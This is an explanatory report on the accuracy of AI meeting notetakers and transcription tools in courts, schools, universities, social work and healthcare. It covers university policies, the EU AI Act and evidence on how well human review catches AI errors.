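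Summaries can also come out in lawsuits, because each side in an American case can demand relevant material from the other during discovery. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that courts disagree about whether people have to hand over AI-created material. The lawyers in the article worry that the tools preserve jokes, offhand comments and inaccurate statements that a human note-taker might have left out. They also fear that sharing an AI tool's notes could end the confidentiality that normally protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. Najder and Loring add that the result depends heavily on who used the tool, whether a lawyer directed them to, and the tool's confidentiality terms. Routine deletion can limit how much old material an institution has to search, but they advise suspending it once an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit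 or an official inquiry.

### AI transcripts in court

In April 2026, a court in California refused to rely on AI transcripts in a dispute about motel bookings. Camarillo Hospitality, a franchisee, had sued G6 Hospitality, the company behind the Motel 6 and Studio 6 brands. A court had already issued a temporary order requiring G6 to release more than $1 million in withheld funds and restore access to booking systems, according to Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026). Camarillo then claimed that G6 had disobeyed the order.

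A federal court told Camarillo and G6 to meet and narrow their disagreement. They met on Microsoft Teams, and Camarillo later submitted "transcripts" that Otter.ai had generated automatically. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* reports that Camarillo argued the transcripts contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer replied that they proved Camarillo had recorded him without consent, in violation of California law.

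In its 24 April order, the court found that neither side was generally familiar with how Otter.ai worked or knew whether its record of the meeting was accurate or trustworthy. It gave the transcripts no further consideration. Camarillo still won part of its motion because nobody disputed that G6 had failed to release $406,958 on time. The court gave G6 48 hours to pay or explain in writing why it should not be held in contempt.

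Camarillo's problem was that nobody could vouch for these transcripts. The order doesn't establish that AI transcripts are inadmissible in general. A clerk who had listened to the meeting, corrected the transcript and could explain how the software worked would have been in a stronger position, though the consent argument might have remained.

eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) covers *United States v. Smith*, a Michigan criminal case in which the court had both the audio and an AI transcript of a police interview. The defendant, Smith, wanted the court to exclude the interview. Officers must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, and in the AI transcript Smith told detectives, "But I need to have an attorney here." In the recording he asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

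The prosecution had supplied a software-generated transcript to make the audio of Smith's interview easier to follow, but no court reporter had verified it. The software had got one word in eight wrong and turned a question about a lawyer into something close to a demand for one. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording, ruled that Smith had not unambiguously asked for a lawyer, and refused to exclude the interview. The error would have helped the defendant, but a similar one could turn a suspect's question into a confession.

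Other evidence prepared with AI can raise the same difficulty. *Magistrate Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message in September. The translator had used AI, but he had also sent the original message, so the decision is weak evidence of how the court would treat a careful AI translation by someone with no stake in the case.

Schools and universities hold their own hearings on exclusions, complaints and appeals, often without a court reporter or the time a judge has. A panel needs the recording to check a disputed sentence as Berg did. If the tool deletes audio after 48 hours, as SchoolAI's notetaker does, the recording would probably be gone by the time anyone complained.

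### From a meeting to a disabled pupil's plan

In American schools, the record with the most direct consequences for a child may be the individualised education program, or IEP. Federal law requires this written plan for a pupil with a disability, and it sets out the pupil's goals and the services the school will provide. Parents, teachers and others on the IEP team develop it together. The school must then provide the services listed, so an error in the plan can change what a child receives for months.

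Suppose a parent asks for 60 minutes of speech therapy a week, the therapist suggests 30, and the team agrees on 30 with a review in January. An AI summary might list 60 minutes, or list 30 and leave out the review. If a teacher copies the summary into the plan, the plan will either include therapy that nobody agreed to or omit a safeguard that the parent may have accepted as a compromise. The parent could catch either error by reading the plan carefully, though that is harder for someone who doesn't read English well or who trusts the school to have recorded the agreement correctly. Social workers in Britain have reported false entries in AI-written care records.

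A different problem can arise when a teacher gives the software test results and notes, then asks it to draft reading goals for a plan before the team has met. The draft might get every fact right and still contain goals that would suit almost any child with the same diagnosis. If the team treats it as finished, the parents in effect lose their say in decisions they were supposed to help make. *AI And Writing IEPs*, from the school administrators' association AWSA, stresses that AI doesn't replace the team's decisions. *Students with Disabilities*, from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, advises schools to tell families when AI has helped with a plan.

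AI may well help with the drafting itself. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which more than half of special educators didn't feel prepared to write an IEP on their own after completing their training. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that when researchers at the University of Central Florida and the University of Virginia asked experienced special educators to rate goals that teachers had written with and without ChatGPT, the ratings showed no statistical difference. In a similar study at the University of North Carolina, teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT wrote goals that reviewers preferred to those of an untrained control group.

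Those studies assessed the quality of the goals, using criteria such as whether teachers in different classes could use them. They are weaker evidence on whether a plan describes the right child accurately or records what the team agreed. In a literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), Bascus, Ellison and colleagues found possible benefits for less experienced teachers, along with risks of bias, over-reliance and less individualized plans.

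Plans weren't always very individual before AI. Many teachers already used software with menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, one of the researchers behind the ChatGPT comparison, has been reviewing 1,100 anonymised plans from before consumer AI tools arrived. She told Blad that she can often spot plans by the same teacher from their repeated language and objectives. A fair test of AI would compare its plans with these earlier plans, as well as with what a good teacher can write given enough time.

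### A survey figure and its retellings

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports on a survey of teachers by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation. The survey found that 57% of licensed special education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% the year before. (A 504 plan sets out accommodations for a disabled pupil under a different law, the Rehabilitation Act of 1973.) The share who used AI to write a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%.

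In the later survey, 31% had used AI to identify trends in pupils' progress and help set goals, and 28% to choose accommodations. Another 30% had used it to summarise the content of a plan, perhaps for a PE teacher with 150 pupils and no time to read 20 full plans. That could be very useful, but a summary that leaves out what to do when a child has a seizure would be worse than none if the teacher believed it was complete. (The percentages overlap, since a teacher could report several uses.)

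The uses listed in the CDT survey did not include recording or summarising an IEP meeting, so its figures don't show how many schools use AI for this. Developers have proposed it, for example at a Stanford University event in 2024, and SchoolAI sells a notetaker for such meetings. A school board would be wrong to quote the 57% as the share of teachers who use AI to take notes in them.

The surveys sampled 378 special education teachers in the first year and 275 in the second. If these were simple random samples, the 18-point rise from 39% to 57% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But CDT also changed the question. The earlier survey asked about ChatGPT "or another generative AI platform" and mentioned only IEPs, while the later one asked about AI in general and, for some respondents, added 504 plans. CDT found similar results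 whether or not the question mentioned 504 plans, but the broader reference to AI may explain part of the increase.

The figures then changed as others repeated them. K-12 Dive correctly reports an increase of 18 percentage points, but Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) describes it as 18%.

A later article made a more serious change. *More Than Half of Special Ed Teachers Now Use AI* (2026) appeared on a website for families of disabled children under the byline Diana Foster, "Virtual Author". It claims that 15% of teachers relied entirely on AI to develop plans "with no human review." The CDT chapter on IEPs has no finding about whether teachers reviewed the plans. A teacher who used AI to write a whole plan may have spent an hour correcting it or may not have read it at all.

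The article also gives the survey's publication date as 20 May 2026, about seven months late. Michigan Public (2026) reported on the survey that day, so the date may be that of a news story rather than the research. The label "Virtual Author" suggests that AI wrote some or all of the article, though a person could have made the same mistakes. If a parent quoted the article at a school board meeting, the organisation and the percentage would be real, and a board member would have to check CDT's own report to find the invented part.

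## Rules and training before the tools are used

Galena's superintendent corrected the claim about the $31 million building within days, but Mat-Su's school board had already heard it. An institution can act earlier by deciding which tools staff may use, in which meetings, and how long to keep the results. Most rules universities have published on these questions protect private information, and only some help with accuracy.

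| Rule | Main problem it addresses | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved tools | Suppliers with no contract to protect data | None, unless someone tests accuracy before approval |
| Block on outside bots | Copies the institution can't control | Avoids a second, unchecked account |
| Features off by default | Needless records | Fewer summaries that nobody planned to read |
| Only the host may record | Recording by anyone who joins | Makes one person who attended responsible |
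| Excluded meetings | Exposure of sensitive information | Keeps AI errors out of some high-stakes records |
| Notice and consent | Recording without people's knowledge | Little or none |
| Deletion after a set period | Leaks and legal disclosure | Can remove the source needed for a check |

### Approved tools and outside bots

George Mason University in Virginia allows two AI tools for transcribing and summarising university business: Zoom AI Companion and Teams AI Notes. Its few licences for Teams AI Notes are reserved for accessibility. Read AI and Otter.ai are among the tools that staff may not use. The university vets tools for security and compliance and has contracts with the suppliers of those it allows, but its notice doesn't mention testing their accuracy. A lecturer can't tell from the list whether a tool will assign tasks to the right people, and the university leaves the meeting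 host to check.

Under the *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* at Canada's University of Waterloo, a host should remove an outside notetaking bot immediately, ban it if it rejoins, and wait until only the intended people are present. The host doesn't need permission from whoever brought the bot. The guidelines don't mention accuracy, but they explain that the university has no data protection agreement with the bots' suppliers, that the suppliers may use meetings to train AI models, and that some bots email everyone afterwards.

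Waterloo's alternative is to use the summaries in Teams, or to paste a transcript into Microsoft's Copilot Chat and ask for the tasks and key decisions. Copilot could invent a task just as an outside bot could. But removing the bot helps accuracy in one way, because the host can correct the remaining summary before anyone else receives it.

The University of Sussex's *AI tools in meetings* (2026) is stricter. Copilot is the only authorised tool, and staff should report unauthorised bots as potential data breaches. If they know an AI tool is running in any meeting, internal or external, they should stop the meeting and ask for someone to turn the tool off. The university presumably means tools other than Copilot, although the literal wording includes Copilot too.

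Staff may find the Sussex rule hard to follow in meetings with people from outside the university. A researcher on a call with a funder can ask the funder to switch off its notetaker, but may not want to leave if the funder refuses. Waterloo's more practical advice for this case is to assume that the tool is recording, keep the discussion general, and send sensitive details later.

Bans also depend on staff knowing about them and following them, and more than half of the staff in the EDUCAUSE survey had used AI tools that their institution didn't provide. People on a call can see a bot in the list of participants, but not a phone recording on someone's desk.

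### Who may record, and which meetings

The University of New Mexico's *AI Meeting Capture* guideline, which covers meetings other than classes, allows only the host to record or summarise. It exempts people with documented disability accommodations, who may keep the output for their own use but not share it. Nobody may send an AI assistant to a meeting in their place, and hosts must remove any assistant whose user isn't there.

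This helps with accuracy as well as privacy, because the host who shares the summary heard the discussion and must review the summary first. A colleague who was ill that day can still read it.

New Mexico also advises against recording most meetings. It prohibits recording if participants will discuss health information, student conduct cases or other data it classes as medium or high risk. But for some other sensitive subjects, including hiring and firing, it asks only for "extreme caution". A head of department planning a meeting about redundancies could reasonably be unsure whether she may record it.

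Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* tell staff to ask that AI assistants be turned off in meetings that involve sensitive information, such as identifiable student information, patient records, employees' performance or privileged legal advice. The university supplies a sentence for staff to use when such a subject comes up partway through a meeting. This is useful because a meeting about timetables can turn to a colleague's illness while the software is still running.

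In the formula from the first section, excluding these meetings lowers *L*, the loss if an AI error gets through, because the remaining summaries mostly concern less serious matters. It doesn't make those summaries more accurate. Somebody also has to take notes in the excluded meetings, and a tired secretary can make mistakes when recording a disciplinary hearing.

New Mexico has unusually careful rules on notice. The host should announce the recording at the top of the calendar invitation where possible, repeat the announcement at the start of the meeting, and give people a real chance to object. Zoom's automatic message isn't enough, because anyone who objects to the recording has to leave the meeting. If even one person objects, the host can't record unless the recording is a disability accommodation. Harvard also tells hosts not to use an assistant if someone objects.

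These rules are fair to participants, but the software makes the same mistakes whether or not people know it is running. Telling people they are being recorded may even make the summary less informative, because they may say less. Harvard lists this among the risks of AI summaries. A summary could then accurately report what was said and still miss what most people thought.

### Defaults and deletion

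The University of Massachusetts Lowell changed its rules in April 2025 on the advice of its lawyers. Athanas (2025), writing for the IT department, told staff to turn on AI tools in Zoom only for a clear and defined need, and not to leave them on by default. A host who has to switch the tool on probably has a use for the summary, and therefore a reason to read it.

Lowell automatically deletes AI-generated material after 60 days. It also cut how long it keeps video recordings and transcripts from 120 days to 60. Staff who need something for longer have to download it to an approved platform. The short period limits what can leak or come out in a lawsuit, but someone who downloads only the summary will have no recording or transcript to check it against after 60 days.

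Harvard tells staff to delete summaries and transcripts once they have served their purpose, unless a legal case requires the university to keep them. New Mexico treats them as university records, so staff may delete them only under its retention schedule, and the public can request them.

### How common the rules are

The best count of such rules dates from March 2024 and is now old. For *If Ferris Bueller Had a Bot* (2025), Azevedo and Valadez searched the public websites of the 135 universities they studied, all members of the Carnegie Project on the Education Doctorate, a consortium concerned with doctoral degrees in education. They found that 122 had some policy or guidance on AI, but only eight mentioned AI meeting assistants.

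All eight raised privacy or data security. One warned that the notes might be wrong, and three told people to review notes before distributing them. Three of the eight permitted any tool, two approved Zoom's, and three permitted none, although one of the last three made Otter.ai available to people with documented disabilities.

Azevedo and Valadez may have missed rules that universities put behind passwords or several links deep. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the same kind. More universities probably have rules now, but the six described above don't indicate how many, because they were included for having rules. Of those six, George Mason, New Mexico and Harvard tell hosts to review summaries. Only Harvard explains how a summary can go wrong, for instance by missing sarcasm or context.

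Azevedo and Valadez argue against strict bans, which would take the tools away from people who benefit from them. They recommend that universities approve trusted tools, extend existing rules on recording and data security to these tools, and teach people the rules. They cite a 2023 survey of about 1,000 faculty in which fewer than 14% knew of any guidelines from their administration on using AI in class. A rule on meeting bots that is buried in an IT page may be even less well known.

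### Ohio's advice to schools

State advice to schools can be more permissive than Harvard's guidelines, under which staff would ask for AI assistants to be off in a meeting about an identifiable student. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce lists transcribing meeting notes among the possible uses of AI in preparing disabled pupils' individualized education programs (IEPs). It also suggests using AI to combine several people's statements about how a pupil is doing.

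The department says that transcription can "ensure accurate documentation", citing an Edutopia article about saving time on IEPs. The article is a weak basis for that claim, given how often transcription software makes errors with children's speech and some accents. The department's advice doesn't include checking the transcript against the recording.

Combining statements carries a different risk. Suppose a class teacher writes that a boy talks happily in small groups, and his speech therapist writes that he rarely speaks to adults. A combined statement might call him "a developing communicator" and lose both observations. The team could catch this by keeping the originals beside the combined statement.

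Ohio advises districts to define which uses of AI they allow in special education documents, and to examine each tool's strengths and weaknesses before approving it. It also advises that everyone on the team, including the family, understand what AI can and can't do. Parents who know that the tool can mix up speakers have a reason to check the notes for their own requests.

### Whether training reduces over-reliance

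Training in AI literacy usually covers how a language model produces text, why it makes mistakes, and how to write instructions and judge the results. This is sensible to teach, but it's less clear that it makes people better at rejecting wrong output.

In Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), 36 Estonian students in their last year of school were randomly assigned one of two texts to read. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other added an explanation of how it predicts words, its limitations and risks, tips for using it, and screenshots of fabricated answers. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this longer text. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

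Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% among students who had read only the introduction, but this difference wasn't significant. They also rejected significantly more of the correct recommendations, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Those who read it accepted correct recommendations about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for those who read only the introduction.

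Someone who checked meeting notes this way would waste time rewriting accurate sentences and still miss about half of the wrong ones. But the study was very small. The margin of error on the difference in how often people accepted wrong answers is about 20 percentage points either way, so the text could have helped a good deal or done some harm. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, but those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

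Making people generally suspicious of AI doesn't seem to be enough. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer, more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed common faults in AI answers, then in small groups predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

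Two days later, these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information. The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. When they used a weak prompt, the trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also got modestly higher marks for their final answers. They were about as willing as the others to use the good prompts, so the workshop seems to have made them more selective rather than just more suspicious.

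The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 who didn't finish all six problems. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources, and checking a summary consists largely of comparing it with a source.

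A questionnaire at the end of a course may not show how people will use AI afterwards. In the French study, pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and use of AI didn't reliably predict how they behaved. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took part in a role-playing exercise about language models scored 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy, against 51.4 for a control group, but they scored no higher on the questions about recognising persuasion by AI. A higher overall score also doesn't show that someone will open a transcript to check a summary.

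Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which the more AI-literate users overestimated their performance the most. The study didn't test training, so it doesn't show that a course would have this effect.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests correcting users' specific misconceptions and giving them simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. Few people can interpret a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test for language models. Staff would probably find it more useful to know that their meeting assistant put the wrong name on four of the last 20 tasks.

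A school office could build a training session around its own meeting summaries. Staff would practise checking them by comparing several with the recordings, looking for errors, and then learning which ones they had missed. The Estonian and French studies did not test this kind of session. Both involved school pupils, not staff, and measured effects within two days, so they are weak evidence of how training would change the way an office handles its meeting notes.

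### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI in their work to support their staff's understanding of it. The Act calls these organisations deployers, and they include a university that uses an AI meeting assistant. The Act used to require deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened that duty in July 2026.

Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the people who use AI for them. They should take account of those people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and whoever the system will affect, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of AI literacy. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and created an extra burden, especially for smaller businesses. A university could probably comply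 by offering a suitable short course, even if staff accepted just as many wrong summaries afterwards.

The Act's much stricter requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education is appropriate for someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

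A system's class depends on its intended purpose. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the supplier intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A tool sold for summarising ordinary staff meetings has none of the four educational purposes, so it is almost certainly not high-risk. A tool sold for summarising evidence about employees' performance might fall under the Act's separate list of employment uses.

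The supplier of a tool that summarises applicants' files for an admissions panel might claim the exemption from the high-risk class for systems that only do preparatory work. However, the European Commission wouldn't apply that exemption if the summaries materially influenced how the panel examined an application, or if the system profiled applicants. A summary that left out a student's illness during her exams could easily influence the panel. The supplier also can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to make the final decision.

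Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, explains that an organisation that repurposes a general AI system for a listed high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the duties that normally fall on the supplier. A university could do this by using a meeting assistant to grade students' contributions to seminars. Under the amended Act, the original supplier would normally have to help, for example by disclosing the system's known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

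The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The July amendments moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, and the date for educational uses is now 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a French university with an ordinary meeting summariser has to support its staff's AI literacy, but the high-risk rules on accuracy and human oversight won't cover the tool even when they take effect.

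The Act can also apply to institutions outside the EU if people use an AI system's output in the EU. A British university that runs a joint degree with one in Dublin might have to consider the Act if staff in Dublin work from AI summaries of the programme's meetings.

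## Whether human review catches the errors

Most institutions that allow AI summaries rely on one person, usually the meeting's host or the document's author, to catch mistakes before anyone else reads the summary. Duke University tells staff that reviewing and editing AI summaries for accuracy is crucial, particularly when handling sensitive information. The University of Regina's *Using Generative AI to produce meeting minutes* (2025) advises employees to "always check and double check the output." Regina also lists fact-checking among inappropriate uses of generative AI, so employees shouldn't ask the software to check its own minutes.

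This is sensible advice, but neither university explains what a secretary should compare AI-written minutes with, whether she needs to have attended the meeting, how long she should spend checking the minutes, or how she can show afterwards that she checked them.

A reviewer can't rely on her memory to check AI-generated minutes, even if she attended the meeting, because people who read a wrong summary often remember events as the summary described them. The transcript may contain the same mistake as the minutes, and the software may have deleted the recording that would show what was said.

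A two-minute check of the meeting minutes might be enough to notice a misspelt name, but not to find out whether anyone agreed to a deadline. If the secretary doesn't record what she checked, a colleague who reads the minutes a year later can't tell whether she listened to the recording or glanced at the headings. A more useful rule might require someone who attended the meeting to compare every decision, task, name and number with the recording within two days, then add their name and a list of what they changed.

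Government-backed guidance for English schools is firmer about the most serious documents. Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans* reports that schools shouldn't leave AI to write statutory documents, such as contributions to a disabled pupil's education, health and care plan, without "a significant professional review". That clearly means more than a glance, but teachers working to a deadline will have to decide how much more.

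### How social workers check AI records

The most detailed account of how people do this checking is *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in social work. It was published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies how data and AI affect society. The researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a digest by the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The interviewees included managers and technical experts as well as social workers, the researcher Oliver Bruff explains in CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, although some press reports count 39 social workers.

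Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that almost all the social workers described meaningful benefits. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one as saying, "It just changed everything for me". Some were working nine to five for the first time in years, and several felt more present with families because they no longer had to take notes.

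Interviewees had also seen serious errors. One tool's record indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the statement before filing the record. Others described gibberish, wrong names, and a child's file that included somebody talking about their cat. One called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

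Social workers checked these records in very different ways. Some skimmed a record for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and then pasted it into the council's system. Others went line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. CASCAIDr's digest suggests that this was partly because staff saw different risks. Some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record, and so had little reason to read closely.

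Training was also uneven, and some staff felt they had received too little to benefit from the tools. The institute recommends teaching social workers about specific risks, such as fabrication and bias, instead of general digital skills. Some councils banned the tools from statutory work, such as safeguarding, while others allowed them there if the person consented and the social worker reviewed the output.

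None of the interviewees said that AI errors had slipped into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. People who volunteer for an interview may be more careful than their colleagues. But reviewers can't report errors they missed, so their confidence in their own checking is weak evidence that it works.

These interviews show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Errors like the invented report of suicidal thoughts could appear in one in a hundred records or one in a hundred thousand. Bruff says the frequency is hard to establish because councils tend to evaluate the time saved rather than the quality of the records.

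Patient complaints also reveal only some of the errors. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, which represents users of health services, reported errors by AI scribes, the medical version of meeting assistants. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 27 such tools in use. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a record that listed demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, for a patient whose scan had shown "null demyelination". Patients found errors like these themselves, so clinicians had probably missed them or not looked. But patients who never read their notes couldn't complain, and nobody knows how many errors they would have found.

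### Experiments with planted errors

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know which errors reviewers missed as well as which they found. The simplest way is to plant the errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained either a false statement or an omission that could harm the patient.

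When 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, between 13 and 15 failed to deal adequately with any given error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Even so, 75% considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental effort.

The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited and missed the errors 65–75% of the time. They must therefore have edited at least a fifth of the faulty drafts without fixing the error, so an edit is poor evidence that anyone checked the draft well.

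Dumfries and Galloway, a council in Scotland, requires staff to edit every AI-written note before they copy it into the social work system. The council trained 1,100 staff but let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look as if AI wrote them. Managers can do this by reading the record alone, so a false statement in warm, personal language would pass the check.

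The simulation was small and involved replies to patients rather than meeting summaries. A host who has just been in the discussion may well catch more errors than a physician in a simulation. But more than one in five of the simulation's drafts contained an error, and reviewers may pay less attention if errors are rarer at work.

A much more encouraging result appears in *For the record*, a September 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare. It cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, review fixed about 88% of the faulty ones. Speech recognition mistakes may be easier to see, such as a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to fit the surrounding text. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard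 to find.

Nobody seems to have published a similar planted-error trial for AI scribes' notes or for summaries of office meetings. Ordinary user feedback can't replace such a trial. In a two-month pilot in 2024, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for fabrications, omissions, irrelevant additions and bias. Such ratings are useful for collecting errors that physicians notice, but a note would count as good if the physician missed its error.

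A meeting host could plausibly catch as few as 30% of the errors or as many as 90%. An institution would have to run an audit to learn its own rate.

### How many errors get through

A small calculation shows why the catch rate matters so much. Suppose a university's staff produce 200 AI summaries a week, 10% of the summaries contain a material error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. These numbers are only illustrative. The number of wrong summaries that get through is

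summaries × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 200 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 8

Each week, reviewers correct 12 of the 20 faulty summaries and approve the other eight, or 320 over a 40-week academic year. Review lowers the chance that a summary contains a material error from one in ten to one in 25. This is a real improvement, but readers who assume that a reviewed summary is correct will still be wrong fairly often.

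The table shows how the weekly number changes with other assumptions.

| Summaries with a material error | 30% catch rate | 60% catch rate | 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (10 a week) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% (20 a week) | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 20% (40 a week) | 28 | 16 | 4 |

At the catch rate in the physicians' simulation, about 14 wrong summaries would get through each week. At a 60% catch rate, eight would, and the university could cut that to four by either raising the rate to 80% or halving the errors that reach reviewers. Halving the errors may be easier, for instance if better microphones and a list of names improve the transcripts.

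The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but some are harder to catch than others. Suppose wrong names and missing objections are equally common, and reviewers find 80% of the wrong names but only 20% of the missing objections. Most of the remaining errors will then be missing objections, which may also be the errors a reader is least likely to suspect.

### What the checking costs

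A five-minute check of each of the 200 summaries takes about 17 hours of staff time a week. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they find 12, or one for about every 83 minutes of checking. The check is worthwhile if a typical material error would waste more time than that or do equivalent harm.

Listening to full recordings would take far longer, at 200 hours a week for 200 hour-long meetings. Even if this raised the catch rate to 90%, it would find only six more errors than the five-minute check, and each would take more than 30 extra hours to find. Reading the transcripts instead wouldn't save much time, because an hour of talk can easily run to 10,900 words, which takes about 45 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A university could justify that time for a hearing about a student's expulsion, but not for a routine meeting.

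The tool saves time only if checking its output is faster than writing the document without it. If a secretary needs 30 minutes to write up a meeting, a five-minute check still saves most of that time, but listening to the full hour-long recording takes longer than the write-up would have.

Long documents leave more time for checking. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time social workers took to write up a care assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The assessment conversations averaged 30 minutes with the tool, so listening back to one in full would take a fifth of the time saved. The published figures don't separate drafting from checking, so some of that hour and a half may already be spent on review.

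AI drafts save very little time on short documents. In a study reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, clinicians who used AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

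People may not notice when a tool stops saving them time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used, and the measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI scribe's note. Social workers had a similar experience with Magic Notes, the tool that Dumfries and Galloway uses. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that they saved time overall but sometimes had to make time-consuming edits. (Magic Notes' maker, Beam, commissioned that research.)

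An employer can also fill the time needed for review with other work. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker who spends the saved hours on a second visit has no time left to listen to a recording. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for review. Her proposal would make a council's budget show smaller savings from the tools, but more accurate ones.

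### Who is responsible for a missed error

Requiring workers to review AI-generated summaries can determine who is blamed for an error without making the error less likely. The supplier designs the tool so that nothing goes into the record until a worker approves it, and the employer requires workers to check everything. If a false statement then reaches a child's file, the supplier and the employer can both blame the worker who approved it, even though the supplier could have built a more accurate tool and the employer could have allowed more time for checking.

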